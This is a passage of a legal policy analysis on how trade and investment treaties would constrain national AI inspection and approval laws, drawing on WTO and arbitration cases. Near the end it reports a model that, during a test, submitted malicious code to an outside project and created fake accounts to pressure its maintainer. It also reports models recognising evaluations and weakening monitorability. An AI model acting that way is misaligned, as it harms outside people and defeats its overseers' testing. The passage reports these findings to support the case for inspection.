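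Canada would reply that models above the threshold are more capable and therefore riskier. It could cite a 2005 case in which Honduras complained about a fixed bond that the Dominican Republic required from both cigarette importers and domestic producers. The bond cost more per packet for an importer with few sales, but the Appellate Body did not consider this discriminatory, because the difference came from the importer's market share rather than the cigarettes' foreign origin. Canada could say that its law covers six American companies because they trained the largest models.

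This defence works for the compute threshold but not for the revenue threshold. The second Canadian company trained a model well above 10^26 operations and is exempt only because it earns less. Canada could argue that revenue roughly indicates how many people use a model and whether the company can afford the paperwork, but a small company's model can still be dangerous. If Canada dropped the revenue test, the law would cover seven companies, one of them Canadian, and the companies left out would all have trained smaller models.

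National treatment only compares "like" services, so Canada could also argue that the models are not alike. Soprana expects customers' tastes and the uses of a service to be the most helpful guides to likeness, which favours the United States if people use all these models as chatbots. Risk can also matter, since in 2001 the Appellate Body considered the cancer risk of asbestos when deciding whether it was like safer substitutes. A model that can help design a biological weapon may therefore be unlike one that cannot, but Canada would need test results to show this, because a count of operations is only indirect evidence.

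A good purpose would not help Canada much at this stage. In a 2016 case about Argentina's financial rules, the Appellate Body held that national treatment under GATS does not involve a separate inquiry into a law's purpose. Canada would have to rely on the general exceptions to defend its law on that basis.

The United States could also compare its companies with the Chinese one, and this complaint would not depend on whether Canada had listed the sector. Canada would again answer that the Chinese company's largest model is smaller.

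All these complaints are much stronger against the approval requirement than against the reporting requirement. A company with $500 million in revenue can report the size of a training run at little cost, and a panel might well find that the reporting duty does not change competition. A panel could decide differently if a law singled out foreigners. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report certain large training runs by foreign customers. The proposal did not require reports on American developers renting the same machines, so a foreign developer selling AI in the United States would have had an obvious complaint.

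### What the ARTs add

All ten ARTs contain a promise not to discriminate against American digital trade, and most also contain one on services in general. The texts CCIA reproduces differ in ways that could matter for a threshold like Canada's.

| Partner | Digital promise covers | Promise on services in general |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Indonesia, Jordan | Digital services and products | Address existing barriers, and add none that treat American suppliers worse |
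| Cambodia, Taiwan | Digital services and products | Add no barriers that treat American suppliers worse |
| Ecuador | Digital services and products | Address existing barriers, and add none that "restrict" American suppliers |
| Malaysia | Digital services and products, with a footnote on the right to regulate | Give the United States its services commitments to other countries, except those within ASEAN |
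| Bangladesh | Digital products only | No discrimination, subject to limits common to all its trade agreements |
| El Salvador, Guatemala | Digital services and products | None |

Ecuador's wording could be the most restrictive for an AI regulator. It contains no comparison between American suppliers and others, so the United States could object even to an approval law that treated Ecuadorian developers the same way. Ecuador could answer that an ordinary safety rule is not a "barrier", but the text does not define the word. Malaysia's footnote confirms its "right to regulate in the public interest", which would help Malaysia defend a safety law but does not permit discrimination.

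It is less clear whether the digital promises cover a neutral law that happens to affect mostly American companies. The ARTs' articles on digital services taxes forbid discrimination "in law or in fact", but the articles on digital services use only the word "discriminate". A partner could infer that only open discrimination breaches the digital services articles. The United States would reply that "discriminate" ordinarily covers discrimination in law and in fact, as it does in WTO law. CCIA sees revenue thresholds in tax laws as a way of singling out large American companies, and would probably say the same about a revenue threshold in an AI law.

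### Approval before release

GATS lists six kinds of market-access limit, including caps on the number of suppliers, the value of their sales and the quantity of their output. Approving every model that passes a published test imposes no such cap, whereas allowing only five companies to sell frontier models would impose one.

A ban is harder to classify because the Appellate Body treated the American ban on online gambling as a quota of zero. The United States could argue that a Canadian moratorium on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations is also a zero quota. Canada would answer that smaller models remain on sale, so it has not reduced the supply of data processing to zero. Canada would have a better case if it refused approval to one unsafe model and let the developer fix the model and apply again.

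Canada could limit the computation used in training with less legal risk. A GATS footnote excludes limits on "inputs for the supply of services" from the rule against output quotas, and computation is an input. The footnote would not cover a cap on how many questions a model may answer each day, because that would limit output.

Approval laws also have to meet the GATS rules on licensing, most of which apply only in listed sectors. The regulator must act reasonably and impartially, and decide within a reasonable time once an application is complete. Companies must be able to have decisions reviewed. Article VI:5 bars licensing requirements and technical standards that undermine a country's commitments if they fail certain criteria and nobody could reasonably have expected them when the country made those commitments. Under the criteria, requirements should be objective, transparent and "not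 more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service", and licensing procedures must not themselves restrict supply.

A developer could easily argue that nobody expected safety licences for data processing in 1994. It would also have to show that the law failed one of the criteria and undermined Canada's commitment. It might say that testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons has nothing to do with quality, since ordinary customers would never notice the difference. Canada could reply that safety is part of quality, as it is for an airline. A published test with a deadline for decisions would be much easier to defend than an official's power to withhold approval while doubts remain. Using an international standard would also help Canada, because adjudicators must take such standards into account under Article VI.

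A group of WTO members agreed on fuller licensing rules in December 2021. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* counts 70 participants. Each participant writes the rules into its own schedule, and the rules do not cover market access or national treatment, as Roy and Sauvé note in *Preferential Frontiers in Services Trade Governance*. The rules require fair procedures and objective criteria, but negotiators left out a general test of whether requirements are more burdensome than necessary. Six ARTs commit the partner to adopting the rules, so Indonesia, for example, could still require approval but would have to use fair procedures and objective criteria.

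### Keeping records and hardware in the country

Inspectors may want training records, or the computers themselves, kept in their country. Article 19.12 of the USMCA forbids a government from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. If Canada allowed OpenAI to sell only models trained in Canadian data centres, it would almost certainly breach this article. The CPTPP has a similar ban but allows exceptions for measures that serve a legitimate public policy aim and are neither arbitrary nor more restrictive than necessary. The USMCA article has no such exception, so Canada would need to find a defence elsewhere in the agreement.

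A duty to keep a copy of training records in Canada is easier to defend. Both agreements define computing facilities as servers and storage devices for "commercial use", and Canada could say that an archive for inspectors is not for commercial use. The developer would answer that it keeps the records as part of its business. If Canada also banned the developer from sending the records abroad, it would restrict data flows. Both agreements protect data flows but allow exceptions for public policy.

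Canada could avoid most of this by letting developers store records anywhere and requiring them to produce the records on request. Indonesia's ART takes this approach to data processing, especially in finance. Indonesia promises not to require onshore processing, provided its authorities have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the information abroad. Most of the other ARTs protect data transfers across "trusted borders" but contain no general ban on local hardware requirements.

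Continuous access may cause further problems. Since April 2026, Mexico has required digital platforms to give its tax authority permanent, real-time access to their data. CSIS's *Reinforce, Don’t Reopen* says it is legally unsettled whether this complies with USMCA's rules on data flows, and criticises the lack of independent oversight and clear limits on other uses of the data. A live feed from every data centre would invite the same objections, but a report on each large training run would reveal much less about the company's business.

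### American certificates for AI products

The ARTs also limit conformity assessment, the testing and certification that show whether a product meets a standard. Indonesia must admit American goods that comply with applicable American or international standards or procedures "without additional conformity assessment requirements". Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Jordan and Malaysia make similar promises. Ecuador and Taiwan accept American standards only if those standards align with international ones. El Salvador and Guatemala make weaker promises, mainly to remove unnecessary testing and avoid disguised trade barriers.

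These promises are written for goods because they usually concern products that arrive at a border, such as cars or telephones. A chatbot that answers questions from a server in Texas is not a good in this sense. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that classifying generative AI as goods in general is untenable. Indonesia could therefore test an online model without first accepting an American certificate, though its promises on services would still apply.

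AI built into a device is different because the device is a good. If an American company exports a household robot with a model stored inside it, the company could argue that its American certificate is enough. Indonesia would answer that an electrical safety certificate does not cover what the model might do. The company would reply that the ban on "additional" assessment covers the whole product, so Indonesia cannot add an AI test just because the United States has none. The text supports either reading. Indonesia would have more freedom to test a new model that the robot downloads after the sale, because the promise concerns goods entering the country and the download could count as a service.

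## Could an AI developer take a government to an investment tribunal?

Some AI developers could take a government to an investment tribunal, but American developers mostly can't in the places where they are most likely to face inspection. No US treaty lets OpenAI or Google file a claim against Britain, Japan or most of western Europe, and they lost the right to bring new claims against Canada in 2023. Where a treaty applies, a developer would probably lose a case against an even-handed inspection law. It would have a better chance against a government that singled it out or let its model weights leak.

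South Korea is a realistic setting for a claim because American investors can file against it under the US-Korea free trade agreement (KORUS), and it has had a general AI law since 22 January 2026 (Eftekhar, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*). Suppose Korea went further and required developers to open every frontier model to inspectors before release and deposit a copy of the weights. To win compensation, an American developer would have to prove that it had an investment in Korea, that Korea had broken a treaty promise to investors, and that the breach had cost it money.

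### Trade or investment?

A developer that serves Korean customers from Texas and has no office in Korea is probably a trader, and investment treaties do not protect trade. Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic drugs, lost a claim against the United States for this reason in 2013. It had spent money preparing to meet American drug regulations, but it did that work and made its drugs in Canada, so the tribunal saw only cross-border trade, as Lightfoot and colleagues explain. A developer that compiles a safety file in Texas to get its model approved in Korea would be in much the same position.

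The Texan irrigation districts in *Bayview v. Mexico* (2007) also lost their claim that Mexico was keeping river water that Texan farms relied on. The tribunal held that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did not protect investments "wholly confined to their own national States". Similarly, a Korean rule could reduce the income of a data centre in Texas, but that would not make the data centre an investment in Korea.

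An American developer that owns a subsidiary or data centre in Korea could have a protected investment. KORUS covers assets in Korea that an American investor owns or controls, directly or indirectly, if they have features such as committed capital, expected profit or risk. Tribunals at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, usually also ask whether the investment lasts for some time and contributes to the host's economy. A data centre easily meets these criteria. *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), an alert for investors from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that permits, grid connections and loans may also qualify, so a bank that financed the building might have its own claim.

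Tribunals have sometimes accepted that a company had an investment in a country where it had little physical presence. SGS, a Swiss company, inspected goods abroad before exporters shipped them to the Philippines, where it had only a small liaison office. In 2004 a tribunal decided that this was enough to count as an investment in the Philippines. Lightfoot and colleagues infer from such cases that any substantial operations or economic impact in the host country will probably be enough. That seems too broad if the only impact is sales, because every successful exporter has customers and revenue abroad.

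A government can also create the missing investment through its own rules. If Korea required every developer to open a Seoul office or keep servers in the country so that inspectors could reach them, each developer would have an investment that the treaty could protect. Eftekhar thinks that even a local licence might make the developer an investor.

It is less clear whether the treaty would then cover losses on a model that stays in Texas. Two American companies, Archer Daniels Midland and Cargill, brought separate NAFTA claims over a Mexican tax on drinks sweetened with corn syrup. Both had businesses in Mexico and also lost sales of syrup made in the United States. In 2007 one tribunal refused to compensate Archer Daniels Midland for those lost sales. In 2009 another tribunal compensated Cargill for them, because it had been supplying its own Mexican subsidiary. A developer that runs its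 model in Texas and sells access through a Seoul subsidiary looks more like Cargill.

No tribunal has yet decided whether software or data can be an investment in its own right. Many treaties cover "every kind of asset", which should include a copy of model weights in Korea. A few treaties instead have closed lists of covered assets, which might not include weights.

### Which governments are exposed?

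According to Quinn Emanuel, at least 2,608 investment treaties are in force, but many of the gaps in coverage are between rich countries. The table shows whether a developer with an investment in the host country could file a claim in its own name.

| Host government | Developer's home | Could the developer file a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Singapore | United States | Yes |
| Poland and eight other central and eastern EU members | United States | Yes, against national measures |
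| France, Germany, Ireland and the rest of western Europe | United States | No |
| UK, Japan, Australia, India | United States | No |
| Canada | United States | Not since July 2023 |
| Mexico | United States | For most investors, only over discrimination or outright seizure |
| UK | Japan | Yes, under the CPTPP |
| Germany, Netherlands, Sweden | China | Yes |
| UK | China | Only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation |
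| United States | South Korea, Singapore | Yes |
| United States | China, UK, Japan, Canada | No |

USMCA made the largest cut to investors' rights to sue governments. NAFTA had let American, Canadian and Mexican investors sue each other's governments. When USMCA replaced it in July 2020, investors got three more years to bring claims over investments they already had. After that, USMCA allowed no claims by American investors against Canada. Canada is still bound by its promises to the United States on source code and technology transfer, but only the American government can enforce them.

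American investors in Mexico kept a narrower right. Most can bring claims only for discrimination after they have invested or for direct expropriation, and they must first pursue the case in Mexican courts for up to 30 months. They cannot claim that an inspection was unfair or indirectly destroyed the value of their business. Companies with certain government contracts, in sectors such as telecommunications and electricity, have wider rights.

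In the EU, a developer's rights depend on which member state it sues. An American developer with a Polish subsidiary could bring a claim against Poland, but the Commission, not Poland, conducts inspections under Article 92 of the AI Act. In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), a tribunal held that Hungary was not liable merely for carrying out a binding Commission decision. A tribunal might decide differently in a claim against Poland, because the EU had signed the treaty in *Electrabel* but has not signed the American treaty with Poland.

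Chinese developers have more investment treaties available to them in western Europe than American ones do. DeepSeek could file a claim against Sweden or the Netherlands if it invested there, but OpenAI could not. Some of China's older treaties are much less useful. Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* points out that China's treaty with Britain allows arbitration only for disputes about the amount of compensation for expropriation. China and the United States have no investment treaty, which may explain why TikTok fought its American ban in American courts.

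Five of the ten governments that have concluded ARTs (Argentina, Bangladesh, El Salvador, Guatemala and Jordan) also have older treaties that let American investors file claims against them. An AI law in one of those countries could therefore lead to both American tariffs and an investor's claim. Ecuador ended its treaty in 2018, but the treaty still protects earlier investments until 2028.

### Using somebody else's treaty

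A developer whose home country has no investment treaty with the regulating country can sometimes claim through a company it owns in a country that does. Britain and Singapore both belong to the CPTPP, which lets investors file claims against member governments. If an American developer owned its London office through a company in Singapore, that company could claim against Britain as a Singaporean investor. Britain could deny the Singapore company the treaty's protection if it did no substantial business in any member country outside Britain.

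The company also has to be in place early enough. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011, Philip Morris put its Australian business under its Hong Kong company, which then brought a claim under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights, because Philip Morris had reorganised when the dispute was foreseeable. Quinn Emanuel therefore advises investors to set up their corporate structure before any dispute is foreseeable, which tribunals permit even if treaty protection is one of the reasons.

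A developer that moved its London office under a Singaporean company after Britain published an inspection bill would probably fail in the same way. It is harder to say whether recent general talk about regulating AI already makes a dispute foreseeable. Australia had announced a particular rule, and a tribunal would probably look for something as specific.

A developer's shareholders may be able to file treaty claims that the developer cannot. SoftBank, a Japanese company, owns part of OpenAI, and Japan belongs to the CPTPP. If British inspectors damaged the business of OpenAI's London subsidiary, SoftBank might file a claim as an indirect owner. Similarly, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has invested in Anthropic, and the US-Singapore trade agreement lets Singaporean investors file claims. GIC might therefore challenge the Illinois audit duty in a claim against the United States,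 although Anthropic could not.

Such a shareholder would still have to show that the loss was its own. The United States has long argued that minority shareholders may claim for harm to their own rights, such as votes and dividends, but not for a fall in share value caused by harm to the company. Many tribunals have been more generous to shareholders, and the outcome depends heavily on the treaty's wording.

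### Would an inspection be unfair?

According to Lightfoot and colleagues, almost 95 per cent of investment treaties promise fair and equitable treatment, a standard that protects investors from arbitrary conduct, denial of due process and breach of legitimate expectations. Eftekhar describes how an AI company might use it. The company invests in a country with no AI law, and the government then passes a strict one, which brings compliance costs that the company had not planned for. The company argues that the government has breached the expectations on which it invested.

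This argument is weak against a general inspection law. Tribunals have said repeatedly that investors cannot expect the law to stay the same unless the government made them a specific promise. Developers would find it particularly hard to claim they were surprised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models.

The wording of newer treaties weakens the argument further. KORUS requires only the minimum standard of treatment under customary international law, and many tribunals think a government breaches that standard only through seriously bad conduct. The CPTPP and USMCA add that acting against an investor's expectations is not by itself a breach.

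The developer would have a much stronger case if Korea had persuaded it to build a data centre by promising in writing not to demand its weights for ten years, and then passed the escrow law in the third year. It could also challenge how officials carried out an inspection. Even if the law behind the inspection was sound, inspectors could breach the standard by acting without a lawful order, refusing to hear objections or passing what they saw to a local rival. A compute report gives officials few opportunities for misconduct, but an escrow holder has such opportunities for as long as it keeps the weights.

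### When does a safety rule become expropriation?

A government can expropriate an investment indirectly, by removing substantially all of its value while leaving the owner in possession. But it does not normally owe compensation when the loss comes from regulation that is meant to protect the public and is proportionate, non-discriminatory and made in good faith. Lawyers call this rule the police powers doctrine, and the leading modern example is another tobacco case.

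Uruguay allowed only one version of each cigarette brand, to stop companies from using names and colours to suggest that some cigarettes were safer. It also required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the front and back of the packet. Philip Morris, which had to withdraw seven of its thirteen varieties, claimed about $22 million under Switzerland's treaty with Uruguay. In 2016 the tribunal rejected the whole claim and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

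The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because Philip Morris still had a profitable business in Uruguay and so had not lost enough value. It also found that the rules were a valid use of police powers, so the claim would have failed even if the company had lost more. The tribunal did not make Uruguay prove that each rule had reduced smoking. Two of the three arbitrators accepted the rule on brand versions as a reasonable attempt to protect health. The third thought it arbitrary and unfair, because Uruguay had adopted it with little study and no other country had one like it.

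An AI regulator can rely on the principle, but it would have less evidence than Uruguay had. Uruguay could cite decades of research on smoking and a World Health Organization treaty, whereas experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. But Uruguay was restricting sales of a product. A government should need less proof of danger to inspect a model than to ban it, because the inspection is meant to find out whether the model is dangerous.

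Few inspection duties would reduce the value of a developer's investment enough to count as expropriation. Reporting compute would have almost no effect on it. A developer would still own its model and could sell it after a two-week inspection or after depositing a sealed copy of the weights. If Korea refused to approve the model, the developer's Korean subsidiary might lose its whole business. Korea would then rely on police powers and on an annex to KORUS, under which non-discriminatory measures to protect public welfare are not indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances.

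Eftekhar suggests that a duty to disclose algorithms could amount to indirect expropriation by exposing a company's technology to unauthorised transfer. But the risk of a leak is not yet a substantial loss, and if the deposited weights did leak, the developer would still have to show that the government was responsible. A minister who gave the weights to a local company would have deliberately taken something of value, whereas losing them to hackers looks more like carelessness, which fits better with a claim under the promise of "full protection and security" found in many treaties. Lightfoot and colleagues think that promise might cover cyberattacks. KORUS limits it to the police protection that customary law requires, so an American developer in Korea would find that claim harder to make.

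A dispute over drug patents gives some idea of how tribunals treat intellectual property. Canadian courts cancelled two of the American company Eli Lilly's patents, one on a schizophrenia treatment and one on a treatment for attention deficit disorder, after finding that the company had not shown the drugs would do what the patents promised. Eli Lilly claimed about C$500 million under NAFTA, arguing that the courts had invented a new test. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2017 because Canada's patent law had developed gradually and the company had not proved a dramatic change. It also refused to act as a court of appeal from the Canadian judges.

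A developer could therefore treat its intellectual property as an investment, but an unwelcome change in the law would not be enough to support a claim. Its position would also be weaker than Eli Lilly's, because Eli Lilly had lost its patents altogether. The tribunal in Uruguay's case reasoned that a trademark lets its owner stop other companies from using the mark but does not exempt the owner from regulation. Trade secrets work similarly.

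An escrow law also has to avoid any ban on forced technology transfer, which investors can enforce directly under KORUS and the CPTPP.

### Singling out foreign companies

A developer would have a better chance with a complaint of discrimination than with one of unfair treatment or expropriation, because even a government acting for a public purpose may not treat a foreign company worse than a local one without good reason. Canada lost a case of this kind in 2000. It had closed its border to exports of toxic waste, which stopped S.D. Myers, an American company, from treating Canadian waste in Ohio. The tribunal found that Canada had mainly wanted to protect its own waste companies, and later awarded S.D. Myers about C$6 million.

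The developer has to compare itself with a company "in like circumstances". If Korea inspected an American model but not a similar one from Naver, a Korean developer of large AI models, Naver would be the obvious comparison. Korea could answer, as it could under the rules on trade in services, that the American model was more capable. In a country with no advanced developer of its own, there may be no company to compare with, except perhaps a developer from a third country.

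Officials can also apply a neutral law in a discriminatory way. Inspectors who visited the American developer every month and Naver once a year would cause a problem even if the law gave them the same powers over both.

### What a developer could win

Compensation is meant to cover only the loss that the breach caused. Suppose the developer's Korean subsidiary makes a hypothetical $200 million a year in profit, and an unlawful inspection delays its new model by eight weeks. If it made no profit during those weeks, it would lose about $31 million. The real loss would be smaller, because customers could keep using the old model. A worldwide leak of the weights could cost billions, but the tribunal would have to decide how much of that was a loss on the investment in Korea.

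Investors also tend to ask for much more than they get. Elliott, an American hedge fund, complained under KORUS that Korean officials had pushed the national pension fund into backing a merger of two Samsung companies. It sought more than $1 billion, and in 2023 a tribunal awarded it about $54 million plus interest. An English court overturned that award in February 2026 and sent the case back to the tribunal, according to the South Korean Ministry of Justice's *Korea Prevails in Section 67 Challenge at the English Court* (2026). Elliott Associates (2026) says the remaining question, whether the breaches caused its loss, is narrow.

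A losing investor may also have to pay the government's legal costs. *Korean Government Prevails Fully in USD 216.9 Million Schindler ISDS Case* (South Korean Ministry of Justice, 2026) reports that a tribunal dismissed every claim by the Swiss lift maker Schindler in March and ordered the company to pay Korea $6.41 million. The case took about eight years.

### Technology disputes so far

Law firms that represent investors write much of the commentary on AI claims. Quinn Emanuel, White & Case and Cooley, whose lawyers co-wrote the BIICL study, explain well what a company could argue, but they have a commercial reason to make arbitration look worthwhile and seldom estimate its chances of winning. Eftekhar, who works for the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rather than a law firm, also describes possible arguments without predicting that they would succeed.

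Despite that interest, the BIICL study found few claims by technology companies, and most did not concern new regulation. It lists fourteen disputes since 2003, eight of which arose from a government contract, concession or licence, such as the right to run Colombia's internet domain. Nine were listed as still pending, one company had lost and none had won damages. IBM settled for $3.5 million in a dispute with Ecuador over unpaid bills. No case on the list challenges a law that requires companies to open their technology to inspectors.

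Sweden excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks on security grounds. Huawei began arbitration against Sweden in January 2022 and is reportedly claiming more than $625 million. The case was still under way in 2026, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. The case may show how much freedom a tribunal gives a government that distrusts foreign technology. But Sweden shut Huawei out of a market, which costs a company far more than an inspection does. Even if Sweden lost, a government that inspected equipment and let it stay on sale would have a better defence.

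Uber gave notice of a claim against Colombia after the country ordered it to stop its ride-hailing service. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later, and Lightfoot and colleagues found no registered claim. Wolters Kluwer reports that Uber has not withdrawn the notice. No tribunal considered the arguments, so the dispute shows only that a technology company was willing to threaten a claim over a ban.

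Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over its management, citing a risk that technology and production would move to China. Sterling (2026) reported in *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* that Wingtech served notice of a treaty dispute on 15 October 2025 and wanted up to $8 billion. The notice started a six-month period for settlement talks that ended in April 2026. It is unclear whether Wingtech has formally begun arbitration.

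The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025 but did not revoke it (Orrick, *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action*, 2026). A separate Dutch court ruling still restricts Wingtech's control of Nexperia. Wingtech has since put its losses above $8 billion, but legal experts doubt that it would recover the full amount (Techzine, *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*). The companies are also suing each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan (about $1.17 billion) from Nexperia in a Chinese court (South China Morning Post, *Wingtech sues Dutch unit Nexperia*), and Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and others (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

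The treaty claim concerns control of a whole company. A government that sent inspectors into a laboratory but left the owners in charge would interfere much less. Taking over a developer's systems during an emergency would be closer to the Dutch case.

**Coupang and South Korea.** This dispute is the closest to AI inspection, because the investors are complaining about inspections. Coupang is an American online retailer that does most of its business in Korea. In November 2025 it disclosed that an intruder had gained access to about 33 million customer accounts. Greenoaks and Altimeter, two American investment firms that own Coupang shares worth more than $1.5 billion, then threatened to seek billions of dollars in damages under KORUS in their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026).

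The investors count 34 investigations of Coupang by Korea's competition authority between 2021 and 2025, and hundreds of audits, inspections and raids by various agencies in 2024 and 2025. They complain that Korea used inspections as a pretext to help Coupang's Korean and Chinese rivals, which they believe it mostly left alone. They compare a fine of more than $100 million on Coupang for favouring its own products in search results with one of $23 million on Naver for similar conduct. They do not argue that a fair inspection breaks the treaty.

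An American AI developer in Korea could make the same kind of argument, with Naver again as the favoured rival. The investors already note that the president's senior secretary for AI used to run Naver's AI centre. That former job would not prove that an inspection was biased, but a regulator could weaken the argument in advance by recording why it chose to inspect each model and by keeping officials out of decisions about their former employers.

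South Korea rejects the accusation of discrimination. In July, it disputed a US congressional report that made the same accusation (ABC News, *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang*, 2026). Korean investigators also found weaknesses in Coupang's security. Because KORUS's guarantee of fair treatment is narrow, the investors will probably need to prove discrimination, not just harsh treatment.

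Financial News (2026) reported that three more investors gave notice in February 2026. An investor can file a claim 90 days after its notice, so all five have been free to file since May. It is not clear whether any has. Greenoaks and Altimeter (2026) had also asked the American government for a trade investigation, but withdrew that request in March and kept the treaty claim open.

Korean courts have so far allowed regulators to proceed against Coupang. In September the Seoul High Court refused to suspend an on-site inspection that Coupang had resisted because it received no advance notice (Lee, 2026, *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*). On 5 November another Seoul court ruled against Coupang over a privacy fine of about 423 billion won ($315 million) (The Korea Times, 2026, *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine*).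 These rulings do not bind an investment tribunal, but they would help Korea show that Coupang had a chance to defend itself.

The investors would also have to separate the harm done by regulators from the harm done by the breach. *Coupang's Korean dominance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company's shares had fallen 50.7 per cent by late September. Korea could reply that any retailer's shares would fall after an intruder reached 33 million accounts. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if customers left after an inspection revealed that its model was dangerous, because they would be reacting to the model's faults.

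## Would the public-safety and security exceptions protect an inspection law?

A white-box inspection law would probably qualify for the public-safety exceptions in trade agreements if it covered only the most dangerous models and treated domestic and foreign developers alike. The government would have to show that tests from outside the model miss something important, and the evidence for that grew stronger during 2026. Security exceptions differ more from treaty to treaty. Those in USMCA and the CPTPP leave most of the judgment to the government invoking them, whereas the WTO's hardly covers a law passed in peacetime. Many investment treaties have neither kind of exception.

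Suppose Canada required inspectors to read OpenAI's inference code before every release, and a panel decided that this was too routine to count as a "specific" inspection under USMCA. Canada could still rely on the general exceptions, which excuse an unlawful measure if a government needs it for certain public aims. Most of these clauses follow Article XIV of GATS, the WTO's services agreement. USMCA and the CPTPP both apply the main paragraphs of Article XIV to their digital trade chapters, so those paragraphs can excuse a breach of either treaty's source code clause.

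### How the general exceptions work

Canada would first have to connect its law to a listed aim, such as maintaining public order, protecting human life or health, or securing compliance with other lawful rules, including safety rules. Under a footnote, a government may invoke public order only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

Inspecting a model for knowledge of biological weapons clearly concerns human life. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology, and testers found ways around every model's safeguards.

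A model that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it is a less familiar threat, but there are now real examples. AISI (2026) reported that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attack failed and caused no real-world harm. A panel would probably accept that loss of control threatens public order, though this incident was far less serious than a catastrophe.

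Canada would then have to show that its law was necessary. The WTO's Appellate Body weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. To count as necessary, a measure must be much closer to indispensable than to merely useful.

The United States could answer by naming a less restrictive alternative. Canada would not have to rule out every alternative in advance, but it would have to explain why the one the United States named was not reasonably available. An alternative is not reasonably available if it exists only in theory, if it would be prohibitively expensive or technically very difficult, or if it would give less protection than Canada has chosen. A government may choose a high level of protection, which helps a regulator worried about rare disasters.

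Finally, in applying the law, Canada could not discriminate without good reason between countries in similar conditions or use safety as a pretext for protecting its own industry.

### Online gambling and plain packaging

The leading case on how these steps apply to services was about online betting. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, home to many online casinos, complained about American laws that kept those casinos out of the United States. The United States argued that it needed the laws to protect public morals and public order, because remote betting made money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and gambling by children harder to control.

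A panel rejected this defence because the United States had refused to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2005 because a panel cannot compare a law with negotiations whose outcome is unknown. Antigua had proposed no other suitable alternative, so the Appellate Body found the American laws necessary.

The United States still failed at the last step because a federal statute on horse racing appeared to let American companies take remote bets across state lines, and the United States could not show that foreign companies had the same right. The panel had also criticised it for not prosecuting three American betting companies. The Appellate Body reversed the panel on that point, according to the WTO's list of its findings, so a few lapses in enforcement were not enough to prove discrimination.

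Australia's plain packaging law for tobacco survived at the WTO without needing a general exception. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged it mainly under TRIPS, the agreement on intellectual property, and the agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers rules about goods. That agreement puts more of the burden of proof on complainants than the general exceptions do, so the four countries had to show that the law restricted trade more than necessary. They suggested alternatives such as higher tobacco taxes and a higher minimum age for buying cigarettes.

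The WTO's *Australia*, a one-page summary of the case, explains that the Appellate Body thought the panel was wrong to find that these alternatives would do less for public health. The mistake did not change the result, because the alternatives would not have restricted trade any less. The Appellate Body also found that the panel had treated the complainants unfairly over some of the statistical evidence, but not seriously enough to matter. Australia won completely. The McCabe Centre's *Australia*, a paper from a legal centre that works on cancer, says the litigation lasted almost a decade.

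Canada could borrow part of Australia's argument and say that a black-box test would restrict sales as much as a white-box test if it delayed a release for as long. But this would not help much under a source code clause, because the clause prohibits demands for code, and a black-box test requires none.

Critics of trade agreements doubt that the general exceptions offer much protection. In 2015, Public Citizen reported that governments had tried to use them 44 times at the WTO and had succeeded once. That record exaggerates the risk to a careful regulator, because complainants tend to pick laws with an obvious weakness, such as the exemption for horse racing in the US restrictions on online gambling. The count also leaves out laws that never needed an exception, such as Australia's plain-packaging law for tobacco.

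### Would black-box tests be enough?

AISI's latest findings are the best evidence against the argument the United States would make, that Canada could learn what it needs by sending the model questions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that other developers and researchers are reporting similar findings.

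Models increasingly recognise tests. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs before its release, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with customers, and an inspector who sees only its answers cannot easily tell whether it will.

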